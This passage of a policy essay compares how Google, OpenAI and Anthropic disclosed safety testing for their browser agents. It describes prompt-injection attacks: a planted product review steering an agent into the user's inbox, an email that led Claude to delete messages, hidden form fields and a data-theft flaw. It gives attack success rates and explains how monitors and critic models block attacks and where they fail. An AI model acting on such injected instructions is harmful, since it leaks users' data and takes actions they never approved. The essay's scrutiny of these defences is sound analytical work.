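"None" is accurate if it means that Google had published no results. But it can also be read as a claim that Google did no testing, which the researchers could not have known and which contradicts Google's own statement.

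Mariner's entry was typical. Of the 67 agents, 13 had a public safety policy, 5 had published results from internal safety evaluations and 6 from external ones. Casper and colleagues decided not to turn these findings into scores for developers, partly because a company could improve its score with perfunctory statements. That concern is sensible, since Google's sentence about "extensive" evaluations would have filled a field without including any results.

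### The second edition, without Mariner

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer agents in more depth, with 45 fields of information on each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers explored some products through accounts and demonstrations but ran no experiments. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts but made substantive comments on only four agents. The researchers also removed the earlier ambiguity by writing "None found" when they had found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed there was nothing.

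The AI Agent Index found little information about safety. It had eight safety fields for each of the 30 agents, and 135 of those 240 entries were empty. It found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published capability scores, often without any safety results. According to the index's website, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents. Google's silence about Mariner was therefore normal for the industry, though that is a weak defence for a company with Google's resources.

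Mariner was on the researchers' list of candidates but isn't among the 30, and they did not explain each exclusion. Google easily met the test for importance, which a developer could pass by being worth at least $1 billion, and Mariner seems autonomous enough to have met the other tests. The most likely obstacle is a rule against limited pre-releases, since Google still called Mariner a research prototype. If that was the reason, the label kept Mariner out of the Index after Google had been charging for access for seven months, even though the Index had covered it when only trusted testers could use it.

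The second edition of the AI Agent Index has three Google entries: Gemini, Gemini CLI (a tool for programmers) and Gemini Enterprise. The researchers did not class any of them as a browser agent. The *Gemini* entry doesn't mention Mariner. It lists the safeguards of the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model and the test results of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the researchers' instructions were to assess the agent, not the underlying model. For outside testing, the entry repeats Google's statement that "external raters" attack the Gemini app, but doesn't name them.

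The AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* entry lists "None found" for both safety results and third-party testing. It also lists a reported vulnerability called GeminiJack, an indirect prompt injection that could extract data without the victim clicking anything. Gemini Enterprise is a different product from Mariner, but the vulnerability shows that hidden instructions were a practical problem for Google's agents.

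Staufer and colleagues did credit Google with one of only four system cards written for a specific agent, the one for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The other three were for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The credit was generous to Google, because OpenAI's had tables of attack results and Google's had none. Anyone who read only the summary would assume they were comparable.

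### What users could find out for themselves

The closest thing to an independent usability test is a five-task trial by Geeky Gadgets, which had mixed results. Mariner found a website that runs Python code and executed a simple script there, but it needed extra instructions to finish. When asked to discuss software engineering with ChatGPT, it made navigation errors and failed.

Five tasks are too few to reveal much about safety. An agent that makes a serious mistake on one task in five would still make none in a five-task trial about a third of the time. None of these tasks involved an attack, a payment or a private account, so the trial also missed the situations where Mariner could have done the most damage.

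Users' most common complaint was that Mariner asked for permission too often. In an article published in or after June 2025, TestingCatalog reported that any attempt to reach personal or sensitive information triggered a confirmation prompt. Testers found the agent slow and said it needed a fair amount of supervision even for a basic Google search.

These accounts are evidence that Mariner's confirmations existed and appeared often. They also suggest that Mariner asked for confirmation in more situations than the two examples on the help page. But they can't show that it asked whenever it should have. An agent could interrupt its user 20 times over harmless searches and then send an email without asking, and the user might never find out about the email.

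Testing whether the confirmations worked would require counting how often the agent asked for confirmation on a set of tasks where it should. OpenAI had published such a count for its own browser agent months before subscribers got Mariner.

### Operator, January 2025

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) appeared on 23 January 2025, 43 days after Google announced Mariner. Operator worked much like Mariner, and OpenAI suggested it for similar tasks, such as ordering groceries and making bookings. OpenAI released it as a research preview to a limited group of users.

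OpenAI divided the risks into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and attacks from websites. It published test results for all three.

OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible 62% of the time without safeguards, 47% with written instructions, and 23% in the final version, which OpenAI had made more robust. OpenAI then reviewed the remaining cases by hand and judged only one truly concerning.

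A separate monitor watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected an attack. It caught 76 of 77 attempts, but also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 1 in 300. At that rate, it would needlessly interrupt about one in ten tasks if each took 30 screens. OpenAI said that after one session of attacks, it had raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The 79% figure may better indicate how the monitor would perform against an attack nobody had tried before.

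OpenAI also tested the model for mistakes by giving it 100 ordinary requests with no safeguards in place. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that having the model ask for confirmation reduced this risk by about 90%.

It also measured how often Operator asked the user when it should, and found an average rate of 92% across 607 tasks. If the same rate applied to purchases, someone who bought one thing a week through Operator could expect about four purchases a year without a prompt. Google gave Mariner's subscribers no such figure, telling them only that Mariner might not always ask.

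OpenAI enforced some user supervision by making Operator pause automatically on some sensitive sites, such as email services, if the user became inactive or left the page. Google could have added a similar rule when it moved Mariner to virtual machines four months later, but it described none to subscribers.

OpenAI gave outside testers from 20 countries access before release and published many of their names. The testers avoided tasks that could do real harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst cases.

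OpenAI added to the card on 11 March 2025, when it offered the model to selected developers. It warned that developers could change the model's basic instructions and use it outside a browser, where a successful injection might do more damage. OpenAI explained how this release differed but gave no new attack success rate, so its disclosures did not improve in every respect as access widened. It published another card when it later replaced Operator's model with one based on o3, whereas Google never said publicly when Mariner changed models.

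### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) accompanied ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with research tools, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI expected the agent to reach more people than Operator had. The card covers the same three risks as Operator's card and adds a long assessment of whether the agent could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

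OpenAI reported how often the model resisted injected instructions. Turned around, the figures give the share of attacks that worked.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 0.5% | Not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 5% | 11% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 22% | 20% |
| Theft of data the agent must first go and fetch, visual browser | 33% | 25% |

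The last row is the closest to the kettle example, in which a planted review sends the agent to the shopper's inbox. A third of the attacks in that row worked on ChatGPT agent, which did worse than the product it was replacing, but OpenAI published the result anyway. It also said that these results were for the model alone, without the monitors, confirmations and automatic pauses around it. The card therefore doesn't show how much those safeguards helped, or how often an attack would have succeeded against the whole system.

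The confirmation results are more reassuring. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of those involving financial transactions. OpenAI considered the 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. A cautious user would still want to know how many transactions OpenAI tested, but these figures are far more useful than an assurance that the agent "aims to" ask.

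### Claude for Chrome, August 2025

Anthropic gave its browser agent to 1,000 Max plan subscribers chosen from a waiting list. Of the three releases, this one most resembles Mariner's trusted tester stage. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* is a blog post, much shorter than either of OpenAI's cards, and deals mainly with prompt injection. Anthropic warned that such an attack could cause the agent to delete files, steal data or make payments.

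Anthropic tested 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios, using an experimental mode in which Claude acted without asking for most approvals. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them. Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as hidden form fields, and reported that its safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to zero.

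SiliconANGLE (2025) soon quoted Anthropic's reported fall to 11.2% in a news report, and Willison (2025) called that "still a catastrophic failure rate". Because Anthropic had published the figure, Willison could dispute whether it was acceptable, which nobody could do for Mariner without a comparable figure from Google.

Anthropic published new results each time it widened access. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, it reported attack success rates for four models. With the improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic added that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from 2026, gives results for the release to all paying customers. By July 2026, Anthropic also listed an attack success rate of less than 0.08% on a help page for users. Mariner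 had closed by then, but the example shows that a developer can include a figure on the kind of page where Google wrote only that its safeguards might not work.

### What the three disclosures have in common

| | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| Access | Research preview for a limited group | Launch with broader reach | Pilot with 1,000 subscribers |
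| Main risks named | Harmful requests, mistakes, prompt injection | The same, plus biological and chemical weapons | Prompt injection |
| Injection test | 31 scenarios | Four sets of cases | 123 cases |
| Attacks that worked before safeguards | 62% | Not given | 23.6% |
| Attacks that worked after safeguards | 23%, monitor not included | 0.5% to 33%, model only | 11.2% |

OpenAI and Anthropic both measured these risks and published the results while their agents were still experimental. OpenAI did so 117 days before Google gave Mariner to subscribers, so Google had a public example to follow. Anthropic did so for a pilot with 1,000 people. Such a disclosure doesn't require a long technical document, since Anthropic's main result fits in a sentence.

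The rivals' published rates don't establish that Operator, ChatGPT agent or Claude for Chrome was safer than Mariner, because Google might have had better results than any of them and kept them private. Readers also can't use the rates to rank the rivals against each other, because each company designed its own test, and one that chose attacks that were easy to resist would get a better result. OpenAI built its 31 scenarios from attacks that had already worked on older versions, which makes a high initial rate unsurprising, while Anthropic used its own cases and turned off most approvals.

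Anthropic's later results show how much the measured success rate depends on the attacks used. In the November 2025 test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the new safeguards. Anthropic then switched to stronger attacks from professional testers, and 16.7% succeeded against the same model with the best safeguards available that November. A user who saw only the first figure would have been too confident, which is a good reason to describe the test along with the result.

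In their May 2025 white paper, Google's researchers let attacks adapt to each defence, a harder test than OpenAI's fixed set of 31 scenarios, and published some very unflattering attack success rates. Google therefore understood the problem well and was willing to publish bad news about a model, but it did not publish similar results for the browser agent it was selling.

### What Google could say in reply

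Mariner's prototype status would be a weak explanation for the lack of safety figures, because Operator and Claude for Chrome were also early versions. Users of an experimental product also need the information more, since it probably has more faults than a finished one. Google DeepMind still called Mariner a prototype on its product page in January 2026, but no statement has turned up in which Google used that label to explain the missing figures.

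Limited access is a better defense for the first five months, when Google could have informed its testers privately. Google described the small group of testers as part of its cautious approach, but nothing found so far shows it giving limited access as a reason for withholding results. The defense also became much weaker in May 2025, when anyone in the United States who paid for Ultra could become a user. Mariner's companion extension later had 20,000 users, 20 times as many as Anthropic admitted to its pilot.

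A third argument, and the one Google has come closest to making, is that it had already tested the underlying model. Google DeepMind made this case in the October 2025 model card, but for the developer release, not for Mariner. Google could also cite the white paper, which is serious security research.

OpenAI also relied on some earlier tests for Operator, keeping the persuasion and cybersecurity risk ratings it had given the underlying model, GPT-4o. But it then considered which dangers computer use might increase, and retested two of them: help with making biological weapons, and the ability to acquire resources and copy itself. Operator scored poorly on both, so OpenAI rated the risk low. Google could have applied the same reasoning to prompt injection through screenshots.

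Finally, Google could argue that publishing results helps attackers, though no statement by Google making this argument about Mariner has turned up. OpenAI made a version of it in the ChatGPT agent card, where it withheld the details of successful attacks to avoid giving future attackers "a roadmap". That is reasonable, since others can copy a working attack. OpenAI still published the success rates, because knowing that a third of some attacks work doesn't tell anyone how to write one. A high rate might attract more attackers, but Google had accepted that risk for Gemini itself when it published both attack success rates and a description of its attack methods.

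## 2026: the closure of Mariner and the documents that remained

Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026, nearly a year after it began charging for access. The first public sign came in March, when Wired reported that Google was restructuring the team and had moved some staff to higher-priority projects. According to The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*, Google confirmed the changes and stressed that it would use what the team had learned in other products, including Gemini Agent.

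Google seems to have given subscribers no notice before closing Mariner. APH Networks, reposting a PC Mag article, reported that the closure came without warning, and Google had still listed Mariner as a benefit of Ultra three days earlier. In a message on Mariner's landing page, Google thanked people for using it, said that "its technology voyaged to other Google products", and suggested Gemini Agent for complex tasks.

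### A closure without a safety report

Journalists gave commercial reasons for the closure. The Decoder said the industry was moving from browser agents to coding tools, and reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had fallen from four million weekly paying users to under one million within months. Android Authority added that agents working from screenshots need a lot of computing power, can be slow, and sometimes select the wrong option.

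None of these reports mentions an attack, an unwanted purchase or a data leak. The closure is therefore not evidence that Mariner was either safe or unsafe.

The available coverage of the closure includes no account from Google of what it learned about Mariner's safety. Google may have published one elsewhere, or used the lessons in other products without describing them. After almost 17 months of use, Google presumably had some idea of how often people cancelled tasks, how often Mariner asked before making a purchase, and whether any hidden instructions had worked.

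Some of the reasons for keeping such figures private had also weakened. Once Mariner had closed, nobody could attack it or be lulled into trusting it. Google could still have worried about helping people attack its successors, which share some of Mariner's technology, but a count of missed confirmations would have helped an attacker very little.

### What happened to Mariner's pages

| Page | Latest copy found | State after the closure |
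|---|---|---|
| Landing page | May 2026, as quoted in the press | Shows the shutdown notice |
| Help page | 9 March 2026 | Unknown |
| Product page | 2 January 2026 | Unknown |
| Privacy notice | None | Unknown |
| List of service terms | 15 August 2026 | Still names Mariner |

The last entry is probably an oversight. Google says on the page that it aims to refresh the list regularly, but Mariner was still there 103 days after the shutdown. Mariner's entry includes three documents but not the privacy notice, whereas the entry for AlphaFold Server, a Google service for predicting protein structures, does include its privacy notice.

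A former subscriber who once let Mariner search an inbox might want that notice to find out whether Google still holds the screen captures. On the March help page, Google told users to delete ended tasks and turn off shared links on Mariner's own website. If the shutdown notice replaced those controls, users needed another way to do both. Google may have deleted everything automatically, but no statement about this has turned up.

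### Proving what a subscriber was told

Suppose Mariner bought a subscriber the wrong plane ticket in August 2025 without asking first, and Google answered the complaint by pointing to a warning on its help page that Mariner might not ask. The March 2026 copy of the page contains that warning but no revision date, so it doesn't show whether the warning was there when Mariner bought the ticket. Google might have published it on launch day, or added it after several people had complained about the same problem.

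The gap in the public record could also hurt Google. If Google did warn subscribers from the start, a dated copy from May 2025 would prove it, and critics would have to drop one of their better complaints. Google presumably has its own record of the changes, but outsiders must rely on copies that someone saved.

Gemini's privacy notice has a much better public record. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, saved copies on 13 and 21 May 2026 and recorded that Google revised the notice on 19 May to add disclosures about newer features such as Gemini Spark, an AI assistant. Anyone who used Gemini before then can compare the two versions. Google also dates its revisions, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives 27 March as the last update. The notice is on a page that Google revised the day after Mariner closed. That page has a section on Gemini Agent,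 so people who followed Google's suggestion to switch could at least find out which privacy terms applied.

Help pages may become harder to use as evidence. In October, Schoon (2026) reported in *Google support pages start defaulting to AI chatbots* that Google was starting to replace detailed support articles with AI summaries and a chatbot. Google put its warning about Mariner's safeguards at the bottom of a long article, where a summary could easily leave it out. A saved copy of a support page also won't show a chatbot's answers to a particular customer.

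### The developer documentation after Mariner

Changes to Google's instructions for developers are easier to trace, because the website Tech Dev Notes logs them. The biggest revision came on 24 June 2026, seven weeks after Mariner closed. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API docs updates* (2026), Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash that day, along with safety policies that developers could configure and a detector for prompt injection. Until then, as Quiros explained, developers had needed the separate Gemini 2.5 model for this. The new version could also operate phones and desktop computers.

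In the 29 October copy, Google recommended a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and no longer listed the 2.5 model. Google described seven built-in policy categories that help its safety service determine whether an action needs the user's confirmation. The table compares these categories with the two examples Google had given Mariner's subscribers.

| Policy category | What it covers | Among Mariner's examples? |
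|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, checkouts, regulated goods | Yes |
| Legal terms and agreements | Terms of service, binding contracts | Yes |
| Communication | Emails, chat messages, drafts | No |
| Sensitive data modification | Health, financial and government records | No |
| Data modification | Changing, sharing or deleting files | No |
| Account creation | Registering on new websites | No |
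| User consent | Cookie banners, privacy prompts | No |

These categories are a better safeguard than the sample rules Google offered developers in 2025, because they are part of the separate safety service and don't rely on the model to follow written instructions. The new policy also requires the user to take over at a cookie banner, a return to something like Mariner's 2024 refusal to accept cookies.

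Developers could switch off "select" policies, but Google didn't specify which ones. Google gives the low-risk example of an agent that archives old log files and doesn't need to ask about each one. Switching off the policy on payments, if Google allows it, would be riskier. Customers of a shopping agent would have no obvious way to know that its developer had done this, and Google doesn't tell developers on that page to inform them.

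Unlike the 2025 version, the newer models do not press Enter by default after typing, so they are less likely to submit a form too early. Each action also comes with a short statement of its purpose, such as clicking a search box to enter a destination. These statements make the logs easier to follow, but they may be misleading if a hidden instruction has manipulated the model.

The earlier sample code for confirmations waited for the user to answer. In the October 2026 copy, the equivalent function prints the safety service's explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting. A comment gives "TERMINATE" as the alternative, so Google evidently expected developers to add the code that gets the user's answer. An agent using the sample unchanged would display the warning, carry out the action, such as buying a ticket, without the user's approval, and report to Google that the user had agreed.

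### A detector that starts switched off

When a developer enables the injection detector, it checks each screenshot for hidden instructions and blocks the agent if it finds any. In the kettle example, it might catch the planted review before the model could act on it. Google left the detector off by default. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) recorded that Google expanded its instructions for the detector on 19 August to include code for turning it on, but did not change the default.

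Google didn't explain this choice in the documentation. A scan might add cost or delay, and false alarms would interrupt harmless tasks, as they did with OpenAI's monitor for Operator. But developers who haven't heard of prompt injection need the detector most and are the least likely to turn it on. Google enables it in its sample code for a complete agent but not in the shortest example on the page, so developers who start from the shortest example won't have the protection unless they add it.

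Google gave no detection rate either. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that the model scored 78.4 on OSWorld, a desktop test that was not run on the 2025 model. It also describes special training against injection and two optional safeguards, but gives no results for any of them. The Next Web complained that Google had not supported its claims about the training with published research or results from simulated attacks.

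### Whether Google withdrew its preview warning

Google warned developers against using the preview for critical decisions, sensitive data or tasks where errors couldn't be corrected. The warning was still in a copy that Tech Dev Notes saved on 26 June 2026, but it isn't in the copy from 29 October.

That doesn't prove Google removed it. The June warning was in a note box, and the same copy has another box explaining which version of the API the page covers. Both are missing in October, so whoever or whatever saved the page may have dropped all the boxes. The other evidence is mixed:

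- On 27 August, Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* still labelled computer use a preview.
- In documentation dated 7 September, Google still advised against the same kinds of task.
- On 9 September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), computer use sandboxes became generally available. These are isolated environments for running agents on Google's business platform, not the Gemini API tool itself.
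- In the October copy, Google attached the word "preview" to only one of the four models it listed, an older one.

Google may have dropped the warning in September or October because it no longer considered the tool a preview, but the warning may equally still have been there. It doesn't seem to have moved elsewhere on the page. The safety section has only Google's general, one-sentence acknowledgment that an agent might encounter untrusted content or make errors. It doesn't advise developers against any type of task. Google's earlier example of an attack, a scam offering a free Pixel phone, is also missing.

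If Google did remove the warning, it should have explained what had changed. Better models and more safeguards could justify relaxing the advice about sensitive data, but hardly dropping the advice about errors that nobody can correct, because whether an error can be corrected depends on the action, not on whether the software is a preview.

### Where the technology went

In a copy of Gemini Agent's help page from 6 May, two days after the shutdown, Google advised people not to schedule important or sensitive tasks, because they might be offline when the task ran and unable to stop a mistake. The advice would also have suited Mariner's users, who could leave ten tasks running while they did something else.

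Google also built an agent called auto browse into Chrome and added web browsing to Gemini Spark. *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities* (Bonk, 2026) quoted a description of Spark using people's "logged-in accounts and saved passwords" to run errands. Mariner ran in virtual machines, where it could reach only the accounts the user had signed in to there. An agent that uses existing logins is more convenient, but a successful prompt injection can reach much more.

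In November 2026, Google extended computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac. Friedman (2026) announced in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* that Gemini could work through apps as well as websites, so an agent may now be able to access the user's own files and programs.

### How Google explained Chrome's defences

Google had explained these dangers well in December 2025. In the Chrome security team's post, published before the general release of Chrome's agent, Parker named indirect prompt injection as the main new threat and described how each defence was supposed to stop it.

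The most original defence is a second AI model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or rejects each action the main model proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the web page's unfiltered content, so an instruction hidden in the page can't reach it directly. If a kettle review causes the main model to try to open the shopper's email, the critic should reject the action because it has nothing to do with comparing kettles. The main model must then plan again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

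This wouldn't stop every attack. If a review tricks the agent into choosing a worse kettle, the resulting action still fits the shopper's request. Parker acknowledged that the critic has less context than the main model, but argued that its task is also simpler.

The second defence limits which websites the agent can use for a task. Chrome's design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Software that doesn't see untrusted page content decides what belongs on each list. For the kettle task, the email site should be on neither. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an attacker could otherwise get the agent to send out private information inside an address.

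Parker acknowledged that the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, and that the separate limit on reading was still to come. Google said only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. The agent checks a fixed list for banking and medical sites and asks before visiting them, which is more dependable because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. A separate detector examines every page while the agent is working, whereas developers using the Gemini API have to turn theirs on.

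Google also invited outsiders to look for weaknesses and offered up to $20,000 for serious breaches. It still published no attack success rate, so readers could understand the defences but could not tell how often they failed.

Mariner was still available to subscribers when this post appeared, and it faced the same threat. Google didn't say whether Mariner had a critic or limits on which sites it could visit.
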